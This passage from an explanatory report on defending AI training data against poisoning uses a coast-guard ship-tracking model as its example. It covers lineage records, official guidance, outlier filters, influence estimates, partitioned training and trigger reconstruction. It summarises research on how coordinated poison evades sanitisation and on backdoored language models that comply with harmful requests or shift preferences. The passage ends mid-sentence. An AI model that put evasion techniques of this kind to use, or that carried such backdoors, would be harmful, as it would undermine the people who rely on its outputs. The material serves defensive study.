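| All data | Unique identifier; source; dates of creation and receipt; hash and signature; each processing step and who ran it; who or what assigned the label; models trained on the data |
| Sensor logs | Device, location and software version; time from the device and from an independent clock; date and result of the last calibration; known faults; suspected interference, with its area, start, end and evidence |
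| Bought data | Contract and delivery number; the supplier's own sources; method of collection; any certificate from the supplier |
| Scraped data | Web address; time of download; hash when the curator listed the item and hash at download; filters applied |

The second clock is needed because many devices get the time from satellite navigation, so a spoofer who shifts a ship's position may also shift its clock. Calibration dates limit the damage from ordinary faults. A radar whose bearing is off by one degree misplaces a ship 20 kilometres away by about 350 metres. If technicians find the error on 1 June and the last good calibration was on 1 March, the developers know to doubt the tracks recorded in those three months.

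The interference field lets developers exclude data from doubtful periods when retraining. If the 1,500 tracks with false jumps from the month of disruption described earlier were marked as suspected interference, the developers could leave them out and keep the month's other 298,500 tracks.

That may be too narrow, since the same transmitter could have shifted other ships' reported positions by distances too small to notice. A more cautious rule would hold back all satellite-derived positions from the affected area and period. If interference lasts for months, however, this leaves the model with almost no examples from that area, and the developers would have to rely on radar and camera positions. Under either rule, they should keep the held-back tracks, because investigators may later clear some of them, and confirmed cases of interference are useful for testing.

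Some devices can sign their own data. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from a coalition that sets standards for the history of media files, recommends signatures that users can trace to the sensing device. Signing makes it harder to alter a log afterwards, but a spoofed receiver will still sign a false position. Authenticated satellite signals address that problem earlier, before the data is signed.

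### What governments ask for

For data supply chains, NSA's joint guidance of May 2025, written with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, recommends that organisations check a dataset as far as possible before bringing it in, sign it when they do, and keep suspicious material out of storage. It also recommends that they consider requiring a formal certificate from anyone who supplies data or models.

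For data from the web, the advice depends on who controls the content. Curators who publish lists of web addresses should attach a hash to each item, and users should discard any download that doesn't match. This would stop attacks through expired domains, but it would also discard images that a site owner had only resized. Sites that publish periodic copies, such as Wikipedia, should randomise the order of copying or freeze edits long enough for reviewers to examine them. Pages gathered by a general web crawler have no trusted original to hash. NSA suggests accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites, and advises organisations that cannot check such data properly to avoid it for now.

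The certificate is the weakest of these measures because it covers only compromised data that the supplier already knows about. Supplier 4 could have signed one in good faith the day before it discovered an intruder. A contract requiring suppliers to report later discoveries quickly would be more useful, and the March 2026 guidance recommends that suppliers report incidents when they discover them.

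That newer guidance also tells organisations to quarantine outside data on isolated systems until they have tested it, and to keep a registry of approved model versions. NCSC-NZ states more explicitly that hashes and signatures verify data against its source but cannot detect changes made before publication. It describes more complete lineage tracking as still under development.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what an AI system's "software bill of materials", or ingredient list, should contain. It includes the hash of a model file, the model's predecessors and any known models derived from it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, it also covers the identity and provenance of datasets. This could help a coast guard that buys a finished model, since it could ask the vendor for the model's bill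 of materials.

### Standards for datasets and models

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, includes principles on securing the supply chain and documenting data. ETSI adopted it in December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard. AI News reports that it requires developers to provide hashes for model components and to record the URL and acquisition time of public training data. An operator that chooses poorly documented components must justify the choice and document the risks.

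Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is the most developed format for lineage records. Version 1.1, which MLCommons (2026) announced in February, can link a dataset, a file or an individual record to its sources, the steps that produced it and the people or software responsible. MLCommons says that 700,000 datasets carry Croissant metadata, but that total does not measure how many use the new lineage fields. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a draft of a rival format for public review until 12 June, and no approved version appears to have followed. Croissant for datasets and OMS for models looks like the safer combination for a coast guard choosing today.

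### What happens when supplier 4's data turns out to be false

Suppose supplier 4 provided 30,000 of the 200,000 training tracks and now reports that an intruder altered all 30,000 before the supplier signed and delivered them. Every hash and signature is valid, so the coast guard's checks found nothing wrong. The developers have already built five models.

| Model | Training data | Connection to supplier 4 | What the developers must do |
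|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, retired | 120,000 tracks from suppliers 1, 2 and 3 | None | Nothing |
| Version 2, in service | 200,000 tracks from all six suppliers | Direct | Retrain on the other 170,000 tracks |
| Fishing-vessel model | Version 2, with further training on 8,000 tracks from supplier 2 | Through its parent model | Repeat the further training on the new version 2 |
| Ferry model | 25,000 tracks from suppliers 1 and 5 | None | Nothing |
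| Version 3, in testing | 60,000 of the coast guard's own tracks, with labels from version 2 | Through its labels | Relabel the tracks and retrain |

With lineage records, the developers can produce this table in minutes. A simple search for supplier 4's files would find only version 2. The developers can find the fishing-vessel model and version 3 only if the log also records parent models and the origin of labels. They can also see that none of the 20,000 held-back test tracks came from supplier 4, so they can still use that test set. Retraining is needed because deleting the bad tracks does not undo what version 2 learned from them.

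Past decisions also need review. If version 2 has been in service for 90 days, it has scored 900,000 tracks. The coast guard can rescore them with the retrained model and list the ships that would have ranked much higher. Some of those ships may still be worth inspecting on their next visit.

Without lineage, the developers would know only that supplier 4 had delivered 30,000 tracks. If they had shuffled all six deliveries into one file without identifiers, they might be unable to identify those tracks. They could ask supplier 4 for another copy and match the tracks by content, but this might fail if the developers had since converted the positions or removed points. They would have to suspect all five models and the test set. Reading 200,000 tracks at one minute each would take about 3,333 hours, roughly two years' work for one person, and would still miss clean-label poison. The safest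 course would be to buy and label a new training set.

### What a valid signature does not prove

A signature shows who supplied the data and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the data is true. Supplier 4's tracks were false before anyone signed them, and a bribed employee could have signed false tracks with the company's own key. A signature also wouldn't reveal that a supplier had left tracks out.

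CoSAI accepts this limit. In its scheme, producers sign their claims, and users decide whose claims to believe and trust a producer less after one proves false. This works reasonably well for suppliers who want repeat business but does little to deter an intruder, who damages someone else's reputation. The signature is still useful after the discovery, because supplier 4 cannot plausibly deny that those 30,000 tracks came from it unless somebody stole its key.

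Lineage does more to limit the damage from an attack than to prevent one. It exposes tampering in transit or storage, because an altered record no longer matches its hash. If data is poisoned at the source, lineage speeds up the response only after someone has found the problem by other means. It can then show which models were trained on the bad data, but not how much their decisions changed.

### Tracking whole files or individual records

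Developers can record lineage for each file or for each track. Suppose supplier 2 sends one file of 2,500 tracks a month, and later reports that a faulty receiver spoiled 300 tracks in one file. If the developers recorded lineage only by file, they have to discard the whole file and lose 2,200 good tracks, whereas lineage for each track lets them remove only the 300. The difference matters most for rare patterns of movement, because a single file may contain most of the examples of one pattern.

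Lineage records need little storage. At 500 bytes per entry, which is generous for an identifier, a hash and a few fields, 200,000 tracks need 100 megabytes. The 3.65 million tracks that the tool stores each year need about 1.8 gigabytes, and even a collection of 2 billion web documents would need only about a terabyte. Labour is the greater burden, because every program that merges, splits or cleans the tracks has to preserve their identifiers. If one old script drops them, data produced from its output can no longer be traced to its source.

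Combining the two levels takes fewer resources than recording full detail everywhere. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* lets developers attach provenance to a dataset, a file, a field or a single value. The coast guard could record the supplier and contract once per file, give each track its own identifier, and record who assigned each label. If an officer turned out to have taken bribes, the developers could find every label that officer had assigned.

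File-level lineage is a reasonable minimum for bought data. It is enough for removing all of a supplier's data, as long as the developers keep the original deliveries and can rebuild the training set from them. Record-level tracking is justified for the coast guard's own sensor logs because interference affects particular ships at particular times. Bobbit's advice to start with high-risk, high-value datasets fits this division.

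### Old data without a history

Most organisations that start keeping lineage will already have data of unknown origin. They should hash and sign this data now and state in the log that its earlier history is unknown. Hashing and signing protect the data against future changes but provide no evidence about its past. Guessing at missing fields is worse than leaving them blank, because later investigators could mistake the guesses for records. The G7 group similarly tells authors to mark a missing version number as unknown.

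Some of the history may be recoverable from contracts, emails and backups. NSA suggests using reference data and trusted third parties to fill in missing metadata, and the coast guard could compare old tracks with an independent archive of AIS messages. A match would show that the recorded positions are the ones ships broadcast at the time, but not that those positions were true or that the labels were right.

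Records whose origin remains unexplained should stay in quarantine until the developers decide whether they need them. They can train one model with the quarantined records and one without, then compare the two on test tracks of known origin. Suppose that 50,000 of the 200,000 tracks have no history, and that leaving them out lowers accuracy from 95.0% to 94.8%. On 20,000 test tracks, that is 40 more errors, which is probably acceptable unless the errors fall on the ships that matter most. If the quarantined tracks contain nearly all the examples of a particular smuggling method, the developers may have to keep that small group and have officers check each label against case files.

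## Checking a training set before the model learns from it

A supplier can deliver false tracks with a valid signature, so developers also have to examine what the tracks contain. The checks range from a script that runs in seconds to reviews that take months of staff time. It makes sense to run the quick ones on every record and keep the slow ones for data that still look doubtful.

### Format, duplicates and labels

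The easiest checks cover format and range. A script can flag tracks with missing fields, positions on land or dates in the future. It can also compute speeds and flag impossible ones, such as a cargo ship that moves 5 kilometres in one minute, which is 300 kilometres an hour. These checks mostly catch faults rather than deliberate poisoning, because a competent attacker will submit plausible tracks.

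Next, the developers check for duplicates. Each copy of a track adds to its weight in training, so 200 copies of one false track affect the model about as much as 200 separate ones. Matching hashes reveal exact copies. To find near-copies, the developers can round positions to the nearest 100 metres and compare again.

Checking label agreement takes more work, because the developers must first group similar tracks. In the earlier example of night stops outside a bay, most genuine tracks were labelled "suspicious", while one supplier's 200 were all labelled "ordinary". Comparing label rates between suppliers would expose this without anyone having to read individual tracks.

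The same comparison can reveal missing data. Suppose 5% of the refrigerated cargo ships in the other suppliers' data are suspicious, but supplier 4 has delivered 300 tracks of refrigerated cargo ships and none is suspicious. If its ships were typical, the chance of finding no suspicious ones would be 0.95³⁰⁰, or about one in five million. The developers can then ask supplier 4 why there are none, though the explanation may be innocent, such as that it covers only one well-policed port.

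Clean-label poison passes all of these checks because, as *SAGE* (2026) notes, each example remains consistent with its label.

### Comparison with a small trusted set

A trusted set is a collection of examples that the developers have verified themselves. The coast guard already gets 7,300 verified labels a year from its inspections. These labels are a skewed sample because officers choose the ships from the top of the tool's own ranking. Sending a few patrols to ships picked at random would make the set more useful.

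*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) lists Reject On Negative Impact among the established defences. Like the earlier test of records without a history, it compares models trained with and without the new data, and the developers discard data that lower accuracy. Checking each supplier's delivery this way takes only a few training runs. The comparison can reveal a general loss of accuracy but not a backdoor because, as *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) points out, the defender has no examples containing the trigger.

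Another check tests whether new data and trusted data could have come from the same source. Two sets are exchangeable if swapping items between them would make no statistical difference. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) proves that poisoned items, as the paper defines them, are never exchangeable with clean data. In practice, though, the difference may be too small to detect with a few thousand trusted tracks. The paper also raises the possibility of an attack in which every item looks normal and only the order or frequency of items is wrong.

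### Telling poisoning from data drift

A difference from the trusted set may come from data drift, a natural change in the data over time caused by, for example, a new ferry route or a shift in the fishing season. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) separates poisoning from drift by intent, since an adversary crafts poison according to a strategy. A data file does not record intent, so the developers have to look for indirect signs.

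The most useful sign is whether independent sources agree. Suppose the share of tracks stopping at night outside the bay rises sixfold in a year. If a port has opened a new anchorage there, the increase should appear on coastal radar and in the data of every supplier that covers the area. If it appears only in supplier 4's deliveries, a fault or an attack is more likely. Agreement among suppliers is weaker evidence if they all take positions from AIS, because one spoofing transmitter can shift all six suppliers' data.

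Timing and labels also help distinguish drift from poisoning. Drift usually has an identifiable cause, such as a storm, a new regulation or a closed canal. It also tends to change how often a pattern occurs, whereas a poisoner wants to change which label the model associates with the pattern. If night stops become more common and inspections still find smugglers on three-quarters of the ships, the old labels still apply. If nearly all the new tracks are labeled "ordinary" and inspections contradict this, the labels are wrong, whether or not someone poisoned them.

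None of these signs is conclusive, since a patient attacker can add poisoned data slowly enough to resemble drift. Automatic drift detectors are not conclusive either. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) showed in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that attacks on malware classifiers also affect the drift detectors that support them, though in different ways. A drift alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but the data still needs checking when there is no alarm.

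### Finding outliers in the model's internal representation

Statistical filters flag examples that differ from the rest. Raw data often vary too much for this to work, so two methods from 2018 use a neural network's internal representation, the list of numbers that one of its later layers computes for each example. Developers first train a separate model on the suspect data and use it only for checking.

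Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that a network learns to amplify a trigger because the trigger predicts the label so well. Poisoned examples then shift together in the representation, which leaves a trace that they call a spectral signature. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each label, collect the representations R(xᵢ) of the examples and subtract their average, R̄.
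3. Find v, the direction in which these centred representations vary most.
4. Give each example the outlier score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned ones, and train again from scratch.

Suppose 1,000 tracks are labeled "ordinary". Along direction v, the 950 genuine ones lie near 0 and the 50 poisoned ones lie near 10, so the average is 0.5. Each track's score is its squared distance from that average, which is around 0.25 for genuine tracks and 90 for poisoned ones. If the developers assumed at most 50 poisoned tracks, they remove the 75 with the highest scores, which include all 50 poisoned tracks and 25 genuine ones.

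Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images per label, after adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label. In nine of the 16 main tests it removed every poisoned image, and in the worst case it left 57 of 250. After retraining, the backdoor's success rate was at most one percentage point higher than in a network trained without poisoned images.

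In activation clustering, a method from Chen and colleagues, developers record the output of the network's last hidden layer for every training example, group the outputs by label and compress each to about ten numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then divides each label's examples into two clusters. This step always produces two clusters, so the developers still have to decide whether either contains poison.

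Chen and colleagues compared several ways of deciding whether a cluster is poisoned. The quickest is to check its size. Clean classes usually split into two fairly even clusters, at worst 70 to 30, while poisoned data formed a small cluster of its own. The most reliable method was to retrain the model without the suspect cluster and then use the new model to classify it. If most of the cluster's "ordinary" tracks are then classified as suspicious, their labels are probably false. With 10% of each class poisoned in a set of handwritten digits, clustering the model's activations separated poisoned from genuine images with almost 100% accuracy, compared with 59% for clustering the raw images.

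These results come from classes in which poison was common. Suppose that someone plants 250 tracks among the coast guard's 200,000, the number of documents that sufficed for the language-model backdoor described earlier. That is 0.125% of the data, and dividing the ordinary tracks into two clusters would probably just separate ferries from fishing boats. The theory behind spectral signatures points the same way. It guarantees separation if the squared distance between the averages of clean and poisoned examples is at least

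6σ² / ε

where σ² limits how much either group varies in any direction and ε is the poisoned share. At 0.125%, the averages must be 69σ apart. If all 250 tracks belong to refrigerated cargo ships, and the training set contains 2,000 such tracks, the share within that group is 12.5% and the distance falls to 6.9σ. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, so the methods may work at smaller distances. Even so, developers should run them separately for each vessel type and area.

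Subtle poison is harder to separate from clean data, whatever share of the training set it makes up. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering fails for some faint triggers, such as a single changed pixel. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on clean-label poison, with 100 poisoned images among 800. The defence flagged 135 images in the category it was given to examine, but for most of the tested pairs of categories, none of them were poisoned.

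### Why coordinated poison passes the filters

Outlier filters work best against errors that arise independently, but an attacker can choose all the poisoned examples together to get past the filter. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five filters that scored examples by distance from the class average, distance along the line between the two class averages, training loss, departure from the main directions of variation, and distance from the nearest neighbours. Each filter discarded the most unusual 5% of every class, and the attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The attacks still raised a spam detector's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

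Two weaknesses explain the result. Some filters rely heavily on comparing an example with those closest to it. A false track far from all others looks odd, but each track in a group of similar false ones looks normal. Removing duplicates does not solve this, because the tracks only need to be similar, not identical. Filters that use class averages are harder to mislead this way, because a small amount of poison barely moves an average. However, they accept examples within a fixed limit, so an attacker can search for the most harmful examples that stay inside it.

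Koh and colleagues also found that poisoned examples need not have a high loss, so developers cannot rely on dropping the examples that the model fits badly. Stronger regularisation, which limits how far training can adjust a model to individual examples, sometimes made the damage worse.

The experiments favoured the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. The models were also linear, which makes them much simpler than today's neural networks. The older attacks in the comparison, whose designers had not considered defences, all failed against the filters. Filtering is worth doing because it forces an attacker to know more and work harder, but a clean result is little evidence that a capable attacker has not poisoned the data.

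### The influence of single records

A more expensive approach is to measure what each record does to the model. The direct way is to retrain without it. If training takes ten minutes, repeating it for each of the 200,000 tracks would take 3.8 years on one machine. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the usual shortcut, which estimates the effect from a single trained model. In the notation used earlier for poisoning, removing track i changes the loss on a trusted case t by about

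Δ ≈ (1/n) gₜ · H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gₜ and gᵢ are the gradients of the loss on the trusted case and on the track, and H and n are as before. A negative Δ means the model would do better on the trusted case without the track.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies this to models that summarise text. It averages each training example's influence over 1,000 clean documents and passes the highest-ranked examples to a second filter that examines their meaning. Using influence only to shorten the list is sensible, because the estimates are rough. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found that the standard formula tends to underestimate the effect of removing examples, especially when a model has at least as many parameters as training examples. They also constructed poisoned examples that the standard formula misses but their corrected version detects. For large language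 models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the effects of actually removing or reweighting the data.

Looking at one record at a time also hides the effect of a group. In the bay example, removing any one of the 200 false tracks raises the estimated chance that a ship is suspicious from 12.5% to only 12.55%. Developers should also estimate the influence of whole groups, such as everything supplier 4 delivered in March. Tracks that plant a backdoor may appear to have no harmful influence, because no trusted case contains the trigger.

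### Random audits by people

Staff can also read a random sample. Suppose that officers check 2,000 of the 200,000 tracks, of which 250 are poisoned. Each poisoned track has a 1% chance of selection, so the chance of drawing at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Drawing a poisoned track does not help if the officer sees nothing wrong with it. If officers recognise one poisoned track in ten, each has only a 0.1% chance of being both drawn and recognised, and the chance of finding any falls to

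1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

Auditing 2,000 tracks at one minute each takes 33 hours. Getting back to 92% would mean reading 20,000 tracks, which would take 333 hours. Even with perfect recognition, finding no poisoned tracks in a sample of 2,000 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about 300 in the whole set.

Choosing the sample well takes less work than enlarging it. A random sample of 2,000 contains 2.5 poisoned tracks on average, of which officers would recognise 0.25. If all the poisoned tracks are of refrigerated cargo ships and the officers read the 2,000 tracks of those ships instead, they see all 250 poisoned tracks and recognise about 25. Officers need a reason to choose those ships, so audits should concentrate on the kinds of ship that smugglers are known to use and on patterns with few examples in the data.

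The recognition rate matters most in this calculation, and managers are least likely to know it. The coast guard can estimate it by mixing 50 false tracks of its own into the sample, counting how many the officers catch, and removing them afterwards. The estimate applies only to false tracks like the ones the coast guard planted. Officers who do not know a particular trick may miss all 250 tracks, even if they read the complete training set.

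### Training many models and letting them vote

Partitioned training limits the damage from poisoned records without trying to identify them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate parts, trains one sub-model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A hash of each record determines its part, so adding or removing other records cannot move it, and one added record can change only one sub-model.

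Suppose that the coast guard trains 1,000 sub-models and that 620 rate a ship suspicious while 380 rate it ordinary. In the worst case, each poisoned record switches one vote, which narrows the gap by two:

(620 − 380) / 2 = 120

Adding about 120 records therefore cannot change the answer, however the attacker designs them. Altering an existing record counts as one removal and one addition and may affect two sub-models, so the same vote protects against only about 60 altered records. Protecting against 250 added tracks would require a vote of at least about 750 to 250.

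Splitting the training set lowers accuracy because each sub-model learns from only 200 tracks. On a simple task, voting recovers most of the lost accuracy. With 60,000 handwritten digits and 1,200 sub-models, Levine and Feizi's sub-models were right 77% of the time alone and 96% together, and at least half of the test images were safe against 448 added or removed records. On CIFAR-10, 50 sub-models were right 56% of the time alone and 70% together, with protection against only nine added or removed records. With 1,000 sub-models, the vote was right only 45% of the time. An ordinary network trained on all the clean data scored about 93% in Tran and colleagues' experiments, although their network had a different design.

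For the coast guard, the loss would mainly affect rare patterns. Only 40 genuine tracks show a night stop outside the bay, so at most 40 of the 1,000 sub-models would be trained on any of them. The remaining sub-models, at least 960, would vote without having been trained on an example of the behaviour.

A variant works better when the developers trust the tracks and doubt only the labels. Every sub-model learns general patterns from all the data without labels, and the developers divide only the labels among the sub-models. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 such sub-models together were right 89% of the time, and the predictions for half of the test images were safe against up to 392 changed labels. This variant could suit the coast guard's own archive if radar has confirmed the positions and the concern is that a bribed officer falsified labels.

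The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a model needs about n clean examples to judge a case correctly, no method can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If this is right, the guarantee from partitioned training is already within a constant factor of the best possible, provided the sub-models learn from their data as efficiently as possible.

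Voting among sub-models can help even against attacks that its guarantee doesn't cover. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), an attacker manipulated 10% of the data used to train a language model with 1 billion parameters. The poisoned data presumably reached all 20 sub-models, so a worst-case guarantee would not cover this attack. In one test, voting still reduced the attack's success rate to 1.49%, from 35.7% for a single model.

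### Poison that survives data-level defences

Filters and audits rely on something in the data that distinguishes the poison. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested poison for which no reliable sign could be found. The researchers used a set of 52,000 instructions with short answers, of the kind developers use to fine-tune language models. The examples looked harmless and dealt with everyday subjects, but models trained on them came to favour a chosen target: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers asked each model in 50 different ways to name its favourite in the target's category, and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on a clean version of the data almost never did.

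The attack survived 11 data-level defences, including a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. Some defences gave the defender unrealistic advantages. In one, a language model judge was told the target and how the attack worked. It caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, though judges given similar information had caught every poisoned example in four other attacks. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on the defended data.

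| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Judge that knew the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Another model paraphrased every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on samples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

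Paraphrasing cut the average across the four targets from 60% to about 33% on this model, and from 57% to 39% on the larger GPT-4.1. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from judging and paraphrasing marginal, which understates how much paraphrasing helped. Still, the remaining effect is far too large to call the data clean.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures failed under conditions they were not designed for, so how well they would work on a mixed dataset, used as intended, remains open. Both methods search for a poisoned minority, but in the main experiments every example was poisoned. The researchers also took representations from a general-purpose text model, whereas Tran and colleagues relied on the network trained on the suspect data to amplify the signal.

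The poisoned share also affects how well this kind of poison works. In tests with mixed data, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 were as effective as 4,000 among 10,000, so success depended on the percentage rather than the number. Buying clean data from other suppliers should therefore weaken this kind of poison, unlike the simple backdoors described earlier, whose success depended on the number. Nobody appears to have tested whether poisoned ship tracks can produce such an effect at all.

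Human reviewers might notice something that the automated defences missed. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test this, but the samples looked benign to them. If officers can almost never recognise such poison, any audit will almost certainly miss it.

### Rewriting examples before training

If developers cannot find the poisoned examples, they can try to remove the poison by rewriting the whole training set. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) have a language model rewrite each training example, using several similar, known-good examples as a guide. The developers then train only on the rewritten text.

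Halloran and Bhatt tested this on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and five backdoor attacks that made the models comply with harmful requests. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time on average. Plain paraphrasing reduced this to 41.0%, and rewriting with good examples reduced it to 30.7%. In a timing test on the largest model, the whole process took 38.5% longer than with no defence. Rewriting a clean dataset in this way did not lower any model's average score on seven standard benchmarks.

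They also tested poison without a trigger, in which 2% of 5,000 examples were malicious. One 8-billion-parameter model complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before the attack and 72.0% after it. Plain paraphrasing didn't help, leaving the rate at 73.3%, while rewriting with good examples lowered it to 33.4%.

Halloran and Bhatt's success does not necessarily contradict the *Phantom Transfer* result, because the studies tested different things. Halloran and Bhatt's poison contained visible triggers or harmful content, which a rewriter can remove. The *Phantom Transfer* poison had no known feature to remove, made up the whole dataset, and was meant to change a preference rather than break a safety rule. Draganov and colleagues tried only plain paraphrasing, and Halloran and Bhatt did not test *Phantom Transfer*, so it is unknown whether known-good examples would help against it. The two studies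 broadly agree that plain paraphrasing is unreliable against poison without a trigger.

Rewriting suits reports and other text better than sensor data. The nearest equivalent for a ship track would be to smooth the path, which might remove a trigger made of unusual turns but might also erase the manoeuvres that reveal a smuggler. Rewriting also needs good examples that nobody has poisoned, so an attacker would want to corrupt that trusted set.

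### Accepting, quarantining or rejecting a batch

The coast guard needs to use these findings to decide what to do with each delivery. It should set the rules beforehand, because a team that is waiting for data will find reasons to accept it. The following rules would suit a monthly batch from one supplier.

| Finding | Decision | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The hash or signature does not match | Reject the batch | Ask for a new copy and find out what changed |
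| An independent source confirms that someone planted false tracks | Reject the batch | Re-examine everything the supplier has delivered |
| Isolated faults, at about the usual rate | Accept after removing them | Log the removals and watch the rate |
| A change that appears in this supplier's data alone and has no known cause | Quarantine the batch | Compare with radar and other suppliers, and ask the supplier |
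| An officer or a filter flags a track, but nobody can confirm that it is false | Quarantine the batch | Read the tracks most similar to it |
| The batch would supply more than half of all examples of a pattern that affects rankings | Quarantine those tracks | Verify a sample against inspections |
| Nothing found | Accept provisionally | Record which checks the batch passed |

One confirmed false track justifies rejecting the whole batch because poisoned tracks usually come in groups. For the same reason, an officer's time is better spent reading a flagged track's nearest neighbours than drawing another random sample. Limiting any one supplier to half of the tracks doesn't require knowing what poisoned data looks like. The figure of one half is a judgement, but it would have stopped the attack in the bay example, where one supplier provided 200 of the 240 tracks.

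Batches should leave quarantine only when someone has explained the finding, never because a deadline has passed. Acceptance has to remain provisional because poison like that in *Phantom Transfer* could pass every check in the table, so the developers still have to test the finished model.

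## Finding and removing poison in a trained model

If poisoned data gets past every check, its effects end up in the model's parameters, or weights. Defenders can look for those effects there, but the tests they can run depend on what they have access to. A coast guard that trained its own tool has the weights and the training data. One that bought a finished model may have only the weights, or may only be able to send it tracks and read the scores. Some defenders also have a clean reference, which is a similar model they have good reason to trust.

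| What the defender has | Test this allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to run the model | Add suspected triggers to tracks and compare the scores | Testers have to guess the trigger |
| The weights | Search for a small change to the input that flips the output | Slow, and innocent quirks can look like triggers |
| The weights and many similar models, some known to be poisoned | Look for statistical anomalies in the weights | Weak on large models |
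| A clean reference model | Compare both models' scores on the same tracks | Two clean models also disagree on some tracks |
| The training data | Run outlier filters, or retrain without suspect records | Subtle poison passes the filters |

The largest comparison of these tests comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that weight analysis is fast because it runs no inputs through the model, but is much less effective on large networks. Trigger reconstruction needed far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach. Teams had to rework their methods substantially to move from images to text, so a coast guard should expect to do the same for ship tracks.

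### Reconstructing a trigger

Trigger reconstruction goes back to Neural Cleanse, a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. They reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Making a clean model mistake most images for one particular label usually requires a large change to each image, whereas a small patch is enough if the model has learned to respond to it. For each label t, the defender keeps the model's parameters θ fixed and looks for the mask m and pattern p that minimise

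(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; (1 − m)·xᵢ + m·p, t) + λ|m|

The mask marks which parts of the input p replaces. The first term is small when the model assigns label t to all the altered inputs. The second term penalises large masks, and λ sets how heavily. If one label needs a far smaller mask than the others, that label is probably the attacker's target.

The coastal-watch tool has only two labels, so neither mask can stand out as an outlier, and the developers would need clean reference models for comparison. If making suspicious tracks look ordinary took changes to 35 of 60 positions in the reference models but only 5 in the new one, the developers would have a strong reason to investigate.

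A reconstructed trigger would not prove an attack. Reese and colleagues found that models also develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts from clean data, such as associating cows with grass. A coastal-watch model might learn that ships circling slowly are fishing boats, and a smuggler could exploit this even though nobody planted it. The developers should repair such a weakness whatever its origin, but they shouldn't accuse a supplier based on a reconstructed trigger alone.

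### Searching for triggers without the training data

Language models make the search harder because they can produce any text, not just a few labels. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, released July 2026) is a test of trigger recovery with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours were answering harmful requests, labelling unsafe messages as safe, writing in a very negative tone, and disparaging a particular person. The defender had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data or clean reference and did not know whether the model was poisoned.

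The researchers describe four methods:

1. Token look-up adds each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appears.
2. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the model's gradients to build a five-token string that makes it begin a compliant answer.
3. Attack-guided GCG runs the same search but also steers the model's internal representation towards the unwanted behaviour.
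4. A curvature scan measures how far each candidate string weakens the link between the input and the parameters that control the behaviour.

Token look-up ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. The gradient-based prompt searches never recovered the trigger and instead found generic jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safety training even if the model has no backdoor.

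Even the look-up result is optimistic, because the researchers had put the planted trigger on the list of candidates. A real defender could try each token on its own but not every phrase, since 24,000 tokens form 576 million two-token phrases. The backdoor that made the model disparage one person had no trigger word. It was activated by the subject of the conversation, so a defender would first have to suspect the right person.

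False alarms were common in some models. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the median unrelated token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to label messages, 97% of random tokens turned "unsafe" into "safe", so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is itself abnormal. That is a good reason not to deploy it, even if nobody finds the trigger.

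The curvature scan helped to remove false alarms. It gives each candidate string c the ratio

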